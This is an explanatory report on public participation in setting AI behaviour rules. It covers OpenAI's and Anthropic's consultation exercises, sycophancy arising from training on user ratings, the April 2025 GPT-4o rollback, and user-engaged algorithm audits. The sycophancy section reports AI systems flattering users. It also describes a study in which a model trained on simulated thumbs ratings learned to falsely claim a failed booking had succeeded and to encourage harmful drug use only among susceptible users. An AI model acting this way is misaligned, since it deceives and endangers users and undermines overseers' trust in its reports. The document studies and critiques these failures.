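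In the human-led version, a researcher read the preferences and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or did not address it. From one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version had missed. But a researcher can't read everything from hundreds of thousands of participants.

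The automated version searches for wording that changes the ranker's choices, but that wording may mean something different to a human reader or to the next model. The human-led version depends on one person's interpretation, but that interpretation is easier to question.

### What 80% agreement means

One way to compare two rankings of four responses is to check all six pairs (4 × 3 ÷ 2). Suppose a participant ranks the responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the ranker orders them A, C, B, D.

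| Pair | Participant prefers | Ranker prefers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | Yes |
| A and C | A | A | Yes |
| A and D | A | A | Yes |
| B and C | B | C | No |
| B and D | B | B | Yes |
| C and D | C | C | Yes |

They agree on five pairs out of six, or 83%. An average of 80% means agreement on 4.8 of the six pairs per prompt. Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average, so 80% is three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement ((0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.6).

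OpenAI doesn't give the formula for its own figure, so the 5/6 example shows one possible method, which may not be the one OpenAI used. It does explain how it calculated agreement for each section of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded every conversation from 1 to 5 for its relevance to a section, and researchers used only the conversations graded 5. OpenAI mentions "pairwise preferences" among the limitations, which makes a count of pairs more likely but not certain. If the 80% instead meant that participants and the ranker chose the same favourite, it would be far more impressive, because they would agree by chance only 25% of the time.

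An average can also hide who disagrees. Average agreement with the ranker would be 80% if four-fifths of participants ranked everything exactly as it did and the other fifth rejected the rules outright, ranking everything in reverse. It would also be 80% if every participant had small objections, differing from the ranker on one pair in five.

A ranker's score is easier to interpret if we know how often participants agreed with each other. If two participants typically agree on 75% of pairs, a ranker that scores 80% is doing well. If they agree on 95%, the same score means the Spec leaves out something that most people share. OpenAI released its data on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, so outside researchers can examine both questions.

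### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. Clarifications covered cases where participants wanted what the Spec was already meant to say, but its wording could be read another way.

One clarification OpenAI adopted concerned political persuasion. The earlier text of the Model Spec allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows such content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gives the example that the model should write a speech on why a candidate is the best choice if a user requests one.

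Other changes are harder to trace. The entry for 12 September 2025 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credits the exercise with "several other improvements" but does not list them. The October edition contains guidance on indirect signs of suicidal intent and an example of legitimate criticism of conversion therapy as pseudoscientific. Both match subjects that came up in the exercise but may have other origins, since OpenAI was also taking advice from mental-health experts that autumn.

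OpenAI refused a change on tailored political content, which many participants wanted more of, because it judged the risk of large-scale individual targeting too high. The rule sits at Root level, and the October 2025 edition kept it. An example in that edition shows why individual preferences may be a poor guide. A man of 41 with two young daughters tells the model how he plans to vote and asks it to change his mind. The model should give him information relevant to his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, but no persuasion designed for him. OpenAI's reason is that anybody could otherwise get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

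OpenAI deferred a decision on erotica for consenting adults because it wanted more research and product work on safeguards first. A large share of participants supported allowing it, and the company had already said it was exploring the idea. After the deferral, its plans changed twice.

- In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that adults would get access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, reported his defence of the decision against critics. The edition of the Spec published later that month still barred erotica in most contexts.
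- In March 2026, after two delays, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. Staff, advisers and investors had objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported.

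ChatGPT's option for adult content still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column.

None of these three decisions shows that participants changed OpenAI's mind. The company clarified a rule it already meant to apply, kept a ban it already had, and postponed something it already wanted to do. The people who stopped the erotica plan held positions in the company or had money in it. The result may still be right, since OpenAI had pointed out that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on the chatbot, and it later wanted to investigate emotional attachment, among other subjects.

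### Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an earlier experiment in 2023 in which the public supplied the rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 adults in the United States used Polis, an online platform where they could agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and add their own. They contributed over 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

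Polis groups people who vote alike and can then look for statements that are popular in every group. Its measure, *group-aware consensus*, multiplies the estimated probabilities that a member of each group will agree. Imagine a group of 900 people and another of 100, and two statements:

- 90% of the large group and 80% of the small group agree with the first statement. Its overall support is 89%, and its consensus score is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.
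- 99% of the large group and 40% of the small group agree with the second. Its overall support is 93%, but its consensus score is only 0.99 × 0.40 = 0.40.

An ordinary vote would rank the second statement higher, but group-aware consensus ranks the first higher. This method protects a minority from rules that most of its members reject, but it leaves out statements that a large majority strongly supports. The protection also depends on the software finding the right groups, and the software may miss a small community whose members vote differently from each other.

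Researchers removed duplicates, merged similar statements and rewrote the selected ones as principles. The resulting public constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities.

The team then trained one model on each constitution. In constitutional training, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to the principles. A model also judges which of two answers follows the principles better, and these judgements provide the reward signal, which training uses to make higher-rated answers more likely. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions, such as age, disability and religion. It did about as well as the other model in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.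 On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question positively where the other model would refuse.

This is stronger evidence of an effect than OpenAI has given, because the researchers compared two models trained by the same method on different rules. But they measured bias and ability, and a model can improve on both without behaving as participants intended. The participants were also American and somewhat familiar with generative AI.

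After the experiment, Anthropic still decided which of the public's contributions to use in Claude. Participants had written the material for a whole constitution, but when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

### A deliberative forum with several companies

A deliberative forum requires participants to hear from each other, which neither of these exercises did. Participants answer a survey, read briefing material with arguments on several sides, discuss it in small groups and ask experts questions. They then answer the survey again so organisers can see which opinions changed.

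Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this approach in 2025 for a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel for a user. The participating companies included Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. About 500 people in the United States and India took part. They were fairly comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks and more cautious about medicine and finance, where they wanted privacy protection and a chance to approve actions. They also preferred agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess them.

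| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2023–24 | Stanford forum, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | About 1,000 people in the US | About 500 people in the US and India |
| Task | Rank four responses to each prompt | Vote on statements and add new ones | Discuss proposals and answer a survey |
| Who chose the topics | OpenAI | Organisers, then participants too | Organisers |
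| Who wrote rules | Staff and AI models | Researchers, from participants' statements | Nobody; companies received opinions |
| Known result | Clarifications to the Model Spec | Less bias in a trial model; one principle used in Claude | Shared findings on what people want from agents |

When several companies run a forum together, it is harder for one of them to shape the questions around its own product, but easier for each to leave the follow-up to the others. Someone still has to turn a finding such as "people want to approve financial actions" into a rule, which means deciding whether approval is a click for every payment or a monthly limit. If users have to click too often, they may start approving everything out of habit.

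### Problems with the method

A company that chooses the prompts has a lot of influence over the answers. OpenAI's participants could rank four replies to a political request, but the ranking task gave them no way to raise a new subject, such as how hard a chatbot should try to keep people talking. The 80% figure also applies only to the selected prompts and four prepared responses, so it can't be used to estimate how satisfied people are with ChatGPT in everyday use.

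Letting participants write statements, as Anthropic did, reduces this problem but hides disagreement about how to apply them. Almost everyone will agree that an AI should be honest and respect people's feelings, but they will disagree about what it should say when someone asks for its opinion on a bad poem. A company could collect statements, use them to choose the topics, and then ask people to judge cases in which popular statements conflict.

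Participants in OpenAI's exercise also judged each case separately. A person may reasonably want a letter written to suit her own concerns, yet object to a campaign sending a million such letters to other people. Ranking the responses to one request does not reveal that objection. Discussion can help reveal it, and so can a question about large-scale use, such as "Would you still allow this if every campaign used it?"

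Averaging opinions is a particular problem when they differ between cultures. OpenAI recognises this and suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults that reflect different values. That would work well for tone or sexual content between consenting adults, but not for political targeting, because the person who chooses the permissive setting is not the person who receives the message. Protecting people other than the user requires a rule that users can't switch off.

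Finally, OpenAI did not ask participants whether they agreed with the wording it produced. It admits that it may have misinterpreted them, and that only going back to them could establish this. Checking a one-paragraph clarification would not take much work. A company could show a few hundred participants the old text, the new text and two responses that the change would affect. If many preferred the old text, the company would find out before training a model on the new one.

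### Why OpenAI keeps the final review internal

OpenAI reviews proposals internally mainly because preferences about single prompts leave out information that matters when setting a rule. Reviewers considered whether a permissive rule could allow mass manipulation, whether the model could reliably infer a user's intent, and whether the company could put the change into practice. They also had to reconcile each proposal with the company's safety policy and with changes already under way. In its 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI adds that many departments take part because no single person can keep in mind the full range of behaviours, the training process and the consequences.

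These are good reasons to have experts check proposals before anyone trains a model on them. Some of the information is confidential, and a public description of how to manipulate voters with a chatbot could do harm. A survey participant who spends an hour ranking responses can't be expected to weigh all this.

They are weaker reasons for letting only the company decide. A small panel of outsiders could see confidential material under an agreement, question the safety staff and vote on a few disputed rules. As with other joint decisions, the case for a panel is strongest where the company would profit from one answer, as it might from allowing erotica. The case is weaker for technical limits, such as whether a model can recognise intent, because the panel would mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own tests.

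OpenAI lists legitimacy among the exercise's limitations because people may find it hard to follow a process in which AI models rank the responses, draft rules and check support for them. Replying publicly to every proposal, and stating what share of participants supported it, would be a cheaper improvement than a panel. OpenAI explained why it rejected the proposal on tailored political content and delayed the one on erotica. But to trace the "several other improvements" of September 2025, a participant would have to compare two long versions of the Spec and guess which sentences came from her answers.

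## Training on user ratings

OpenAI's August 2025 exercise reached about 1,000 people. Far more users influence a chatbot by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, choosing between two answers, or coming back the next day. Developers collect these reactions at almost no cost and use them to choose between versions of a model and to train new ones. People who rate answers therefore shape the model itself, which outsiders in participatory projects rarely do. Their ratings can also teach a model *sycophancy*, a tendency to please or agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests.

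### How a rating reaches the model

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a base model on ideal responses written by people or other models. It then applies reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score the model's answers on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them.

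Users' reactions come in three forms.

- *Thumbs* judge one answer at a time. A developer can turn them into a reward signal.
- *Side-by-side choices* show which of two answers a person prefers. Developers often use such choices to train a *preference model*, which can then score answers that nobody has rated.
- *Usage data* record what people do, such as how often they return. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a router that decided which model should handle each question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company kept training the router on which responses people preferred, when they switched models by hand, and how often answers were correct.

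OpenAI also uses these reactions to decide what to release. In an A/B test, a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices and usage. This makes the A/B test a poor check on training that relied on the same reactions. If people overrate flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and the A/B test will then make that model look like an improvement.

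### Weighing approval against quality

A developer who trains on several signals has to combine them, and the simplest method is a weighted average. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her business plan is ready to show to a bank. The chatbot could give a candid answer, that she left out the rent, or a flattering one, that the plan is impressive. The scores below are illustrative.

| Answer | Quality | User approval |
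|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If approval has weight *w*, quality has weight 1 − *w*, and the total scores are:

- Candid: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.9 − 0.5*w*
- Flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.5 + 0.4*w* is greater than 0.9 − 0.5*w*. This simplifies to 0.9*w* > 0.4, or *w* > 4/9 (about 0.44).

A developer can cross this threshold without meaning to care less about quality. Suppose quality has a weight of 0.6 and approval 0.4, so the candid answer scores 0.70 and the flattering answer 0.66. Engineers then add thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new signal with a fifth of the total weight, and shrink the other weights in proportion, which reduces the weight on quality to 0.48. If thumbs ratings favour the same answers as the old approval signal, approval now has a combined weight of 0.52, and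 the flattering answer scores 0.71 while the candid answer scores 0.64.

A lenient quality score has a similar effect. If the grader gave the flattering answer 0.7 for quality instead of 0.5, the threshold would drop from 4/9 to 2/7 (about 0.29). The threshold differs from prompt to prompt, so a real model would become gradually more flattering as the weight on approval rose.

### What researchers had found by 2024

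In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five tended to praise a text more if the user claimed to have written it or to like it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out whether human choices encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a model of the form

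P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α measures how much people care about that feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of zero gives 50%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of what people chose. But no single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. The raters preferred agreement only mildly, but reinforcement learning can amplify that preference by rewarding agreement repeatedly.

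The researchers also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the sycophantic answer, which the researchers had picked from 4,096 attempts for its persuasiveness, while the correction gave no explanation. The model usually scored corrections that explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, people paid for small online tasks, also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on hard topics. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and users who do would probably be more inclined to prefer an answer that agrees with them.

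Ratings are not the only cause. Sycophancy was already present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other models to simulate users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they retrained it to give more answers like those that had earned a thumbs-up.

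Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but its tool failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage them to act on it.

In the drug-taking example, the researchers made only some users susceptible, since it may be unrealistic to assume that every user would reward encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It learned to do this because a model that treats the two groups differently can get high ratings from both.

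The researchers' remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, hardly reduced the harm, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the chatbot began talking users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to flag the trained models.

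These results come from simulated users and models far weaker than today's. They show that a model can learn targeted manipulation from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but not how often this happens with real people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, every few months. For the April 2025 update, engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

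Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision from New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily when using it. Daily return had become an important measure for the company.

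OpenAI's fixed tests of behaviour also looked good, but none measured sycophancy. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI says some staff who tested the model by hand found that it "felt" slightly off and were more concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and had opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never became part of the formal review. In either case, the testers could advise but not stop the launch, and OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it.

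The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Some cases were more serious. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one user who had stopped taking medication reported hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated them for speaking the truth. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

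OpenAI concluded that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, more simply, that the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too, as Altman acknowledged when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI says it added the ratings signal in April, so the signal can't explain all of the flattery, and removing it did not give users a candid model. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

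Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix, and that fully addressing it would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Three months later, Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had done any of this, because the company had published only summaries and had not arranged independent checks.

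There is good evidence that OpenAI introduced a sycophancy test. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests of the main model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI designed both the training signal and the tests. If the same kind of grader produced both, the improvement may partly reflect what that grader detects.

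OpenAI has since turned to related risks, reporting in October 2025 that it had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to improve responses to people in distress. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report for ChatGPT's new default models, came a year after GPT-5 and covered emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, but had no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy internally, but without a published score, outsiders can't tell whether the 2025 improvement has lasted.

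OpenAI's promise to block launches is harder to judge. The GPT-5.6 report includes tests using long, deliberately difficult conversations with simulated users. On self-harm, the new model, Sol, gave acceptable answers 90.1% of the time, down from 96.7% for the version it replaced. The rate of unacceptable answers tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, though versions before June had done worse than Sol. OpenAI launched the model, noting that experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the difference. This reasoning is better than that of April 2025, because the live experiments measured how often answers were bad rather than how popular they were. Still, OpenAI again launched a model despite a warning sign in one of its tests.

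OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. The company introduced them for a model with dangerous hacking abilities, so they are weak evidence that a ChatGPT update could be blocked for flattering users.

OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce small changes. In May 2026 it published a note on an update that made answers easier to read and less heavy on bullet points, but the note listed no known limitations. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced another update, designed partly to correct users when agreeing would not help them. Readers had to open the separate safety report to learn about the self-harm result.

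### What people prefer, and what it does to them

Less agreeable models can be unpopular. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o but later brought it back, then made GPT-5 warmer with phrases such as "Good question". The company said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, but Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how such praise differed from sycophancy.

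Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. A company that gives thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings less weight in training can still favour flattery if it judges success by how often people return.

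The complaints came from people who felt strongly enough to complain, so they can't be used to estimate what share of users prefers agreeable answers. In a controlled experiment, researchers would randomly assign people to a candid or a flattering chatbot, record their ratings, and later check what they had decided and whether they regretted it.

An earlier experiment by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mainly tested whether ChatGPT's humanlike voice affected users' emotional wellbeing. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot every day for a month. Voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have talked to it more. Either way, frequent use is a bad measure of whether a chatbot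 benefits someone.

An average rating can also hide harm to the most vulnerable users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of 800 million. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. Even if the new version made all seven worse, their ratings would barely affect the result, and they might rate it highly. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how often the chatbot caused the crisis, but they show how severe the problems hidden by a good average rating can be.

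Sycophancy also varies by subject. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. User ratings are a problem for relationship advice because the partner or relative on the other side of the quarrel is an affected non-user and cannot rate the advice.

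Facts are easier to test. Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that users who kept pushing could get chatbots to repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. The university adds that companies have made substantial changes since the study, according to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026). Users still disagree about how much has improved. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users said ChatGPT flatters as much as ever, but the reporter reached a different conclusion after five tests of his own, which are too few to settle the matter.

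### Remedies

#### Delayed ratings

A company could ask users to rate an answer a week after they receive it. Someone whose chatbot falsely confirmed a flight would rate that answer much lower after going to the airport. Delaying the rating addresses one cause that Williams and colleagues identify, that people reward what pleases them now and discover the harm later.

Delayed ratings work less well when the harm is a false belief, because a user who still wrongly thinks his business idea is brilliant will still be satisfied with the answer. Fewer people will reply to a delayed request, and those who do may have forgotten the answer. Training for long-term approval could even encourage slower forms of manipulation. Williams and colleagues tried training over longer conversations and found no significant increase in harm, but they attributed this to unstable training and expect better methods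 to make manipulation more effective. Delayed ratings are therefore safer as a check on a finished model than as a reward signal. Return visits can't replace them, because people also return out of habit or dependence.

#### Separate scores for accuracy and satisfaction

A company that scores quality and approval separately can require a minimum quality score before it considers approval. In the business-plan example, a minimum of 0.8 would exclude the flattering answer, whatever the weight on approval. Among the answers that passed, the company could safely prefer the one users liked best, which would often be the one with the kindest wording.

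Quality is hard to measure. For GPT-5, OpenAI had an AI grader check facts and compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers. They agreed 75% of the time, and when they disagreed, OpenAI found that the grader had often spotted a real error the reviewers had missed. A grader can look up the rent on a shop, but judging whether the shop will succeed is harder to check against facts, so OpenAI also needs a rule for what a good answer looks like in such cases. In August 2026 OpenAI revised the Model Spec to clarify how its models should handle false or unsupported premises.

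User feedback can improve accuracy if the developer treats it as a report of a possible error rather than as a score. OpenAI collects conversations that users have flagged as containing factual errors, removes identifying details, and tests new models on them. The GPT-5.6 model for paying users made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on these conversations than its predecessor. The developer can check whether a flagged answer is wrong, so a model gains nothing by pleasing the user who flagged it.

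#### Launch-blocking tests

A test can stop a bad launch only if the company sets the pass mark before it sees the A/B results. Otherwise a product team with a popular new version will find reasons to discount a failed test. The company should also publish the score, so outsiders can notice when it gets worse.

Such tests have to imitate the users most likely to be harmed, because the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained behaved well with almost everyone else. Testers should also switch memory on, because OpenAI found that it sometimes made sycophancy worse. OpenAI has since made ChatGPT's default model more personal, which could increase people's reliance on it, as Axios noted in *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

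#### Expert vetoes

If the testers had had a veto, they would probably have stopped the April 2025 update. Testers can notice problems that the company doesn't yet know about and so hasn't written tests for. But "it feels off" is a weak reason to hold back a product indefinitely, and testers employed by the company may hesitate to overrule their managers.

A temporary veto would be easier to accept. Testers could delay a launch for two weeks by stating their concern in writing, and the company would use the time to build a test for it. If the launch then went ahead, an executive would have to sign a written reply to the concern. In April 2025, two weeks would have been enough to test how the model responded to a few hundred bad business ideas.

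### Is a rating participation?

People who rate answers influence the model, often more than people who attend workshops. But a thumbs-up does not include a reason. The user may mean that an answer was correct, that it was kind, or that it got her homework done. She does not know whether the company will train on her rating, how much weight it will have, or that strangers may get different answers because of it. Unlike people in a consultation, she also does not know what question she is answering, because the company decides afterwards how to interpret her rating.

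Rating an answer without knowing what the rating may change is closer to supplying data than to taking part in a decision. The users who mocked ChatGPT in April 2025 influenced it more clearly than those who rated it in the A/B test, because they could explain what was wrong. A company could bring ratings closer to consultation by stating next to the button what a rating may change, asking for a reason, and publishing what it learned and changed as a result.

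Consent is a separate problem because a rating is attached to a conversation. OpenAI lists user-provided information among the training data for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 but does not say how much comes from chats, ratings or other sources. Someone who flags a false statement about her illness may expect a correction, but may not expect the conversation to be used to test later models, even with her name removed.

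If a single switch covers every use of a rating, people have to choose between privacy and reporting a fault. A company should therefore ask for separate permission to count a rating, to let staff read the conversation, and to train on its text. If training is on by default, the company knows only that the user hasn't turned it off. Partnership on AI's standard of active consent would require the company to ask her first.

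Even perfect consent would protect only the person who gives it. A user can agree to the use of her own chats, but her thumbs-up for a flattering answer also affects people who never agreed to be flattered. If the users who refuse to share their chats are also those who most dislike flattery, the remaining ratings will favour it more. Whatever their settings, users have no say in how much weight training gives to user approval. A company could consult a public panel on this by showing it pairs of candid and flattering answers to other people's problems and asking which answer the model should give.

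## Having users test AI systems and report faults

A fault report describes what went wrong and whom it could hurt, so engineers know what to look for, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that somebody disliked an answer. Companies can collect fault reports by asking ordinary users to search for faults, or by giving people a way to complain when they come across one. Business customers and employees have their own channels.

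### Why users find faults that specialists miss

In 2020 a researcher posted a picture on Twitter to show that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's own software, which predicted where people would look first in a picture and cropped around that point, then cut the colleague out. Other users posted their own test pictures, adding evidence for and against a racial pattern. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) gave this behaviour its name and divides it into four phases: someone notices a fault, tells others, tests possible explanations with them and, in the best case, gets the company to repair it.

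Twitter had tested its image-cropping software for bias before launch. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, staff put two faces in one image and checked which one the software selected, comparing white faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and men with women. But users posted pictures that the company hadn't anticipated.

Shen and colleagues give three main reasons why specialists miss faults. Specialists may lack the cultural background to recognise an insult. Some faults appear only in situations that are hard to imitate in a laboratory, and people's habits change after testing ends. One team spent months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Users can notice such faults without understanding the algorithm. Guests on Booking.com, for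 example, began investigating its ratings because the scores did not match their expectations.

These cases became public, so we can't learn from them how many faults users overlook or how many complaints nobody takes up. Users can also be right about a single picture but wrong about the overall pattern. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports a larger test that the company ran after the complaints. The software did favour white people over Black people, by 4% relative to equal treatment. But it favoured women over men by 8%, although users had posted examples of the opposite. Twitter also found no evidence for another complaint, that the software tended to focus on women's bodies. The complaints showed Twitter where to look, but the company needed a systematic test to find out which were typical.

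### The steps of a user-engaged audit

A *user-engaged audit* is an organised search for a system's faults in which ordinary users do part of the testing. It has seven steps.

1. Recruit people whose backgrounds and habits differ from the developers'.
2. Brief them on the system and on what counts as a fault.
3. Let them explore it.
4. Have them report what they find, with the input, the output and the reason it matters.
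5. Group similar reports.
6. Verify that the fault is real and find out how often it occurs.
7. Fix it and reply to the people who reported it.

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews about how companies manage this with 12 practitioners working in the United States for nine technology companies. All but one also helped to sketch an ideal audit process. All 12 had already tried involving users, three on their own initiative, so the average company probably does less to involve them.

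All 12 had trouble recruiting. Six relied heavily on personal contacts or previous users, which did not help them reach communities nobody on the team knew. One American team wanted people from Japan and Korea to judge whether its labels for a disputed sea were offensive, but it had few Asian colleagues who could make introductions.

Eight practitioners wanted to guide testers more closely when briefing them, for instance with a list of known harms, while six feared that guidance would send testers to areas the company had already checked. A sensible compromise would be to let testers explore freely first and give them the list halfway through. One practitioner raised the deeper problem that company-led audits look for mistakes in a product and give testers no chance to say that the product shouldn't exist.

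Grouping reports is harder than counting votes, because a person who disagrees with everybody else may be right. A company that pays people to label photographs can discard that person's answers, but in an audit they may be the only one who recognises a slur. The practitioners knew this, but all 12 said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers. A product manager called one of them "distracting and counterproductive" for bringing a complicated story instead of a percentage. The same practitioner described a vicious circle in which the company would not pay for tests with a small language community until somebody produced large-scale data about that community.

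Companies may take a long time to fix even a verified fault. Eight practitioners said that companies attend to some groups' complaints before others'. One expected the business team to prioritize a complaint from researchers at a major institute over the same complaint from one person at a community college. Several also feared bad publicity if testers went to the press. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from computer security, under which the person who finds a fault keeps it private for an agreed period, then may publish it if the company hasn't fixed it. The company would still decide what to repair, but it would risk bad publicity if it ignored a report.

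### WeAudit: helping people explore and report

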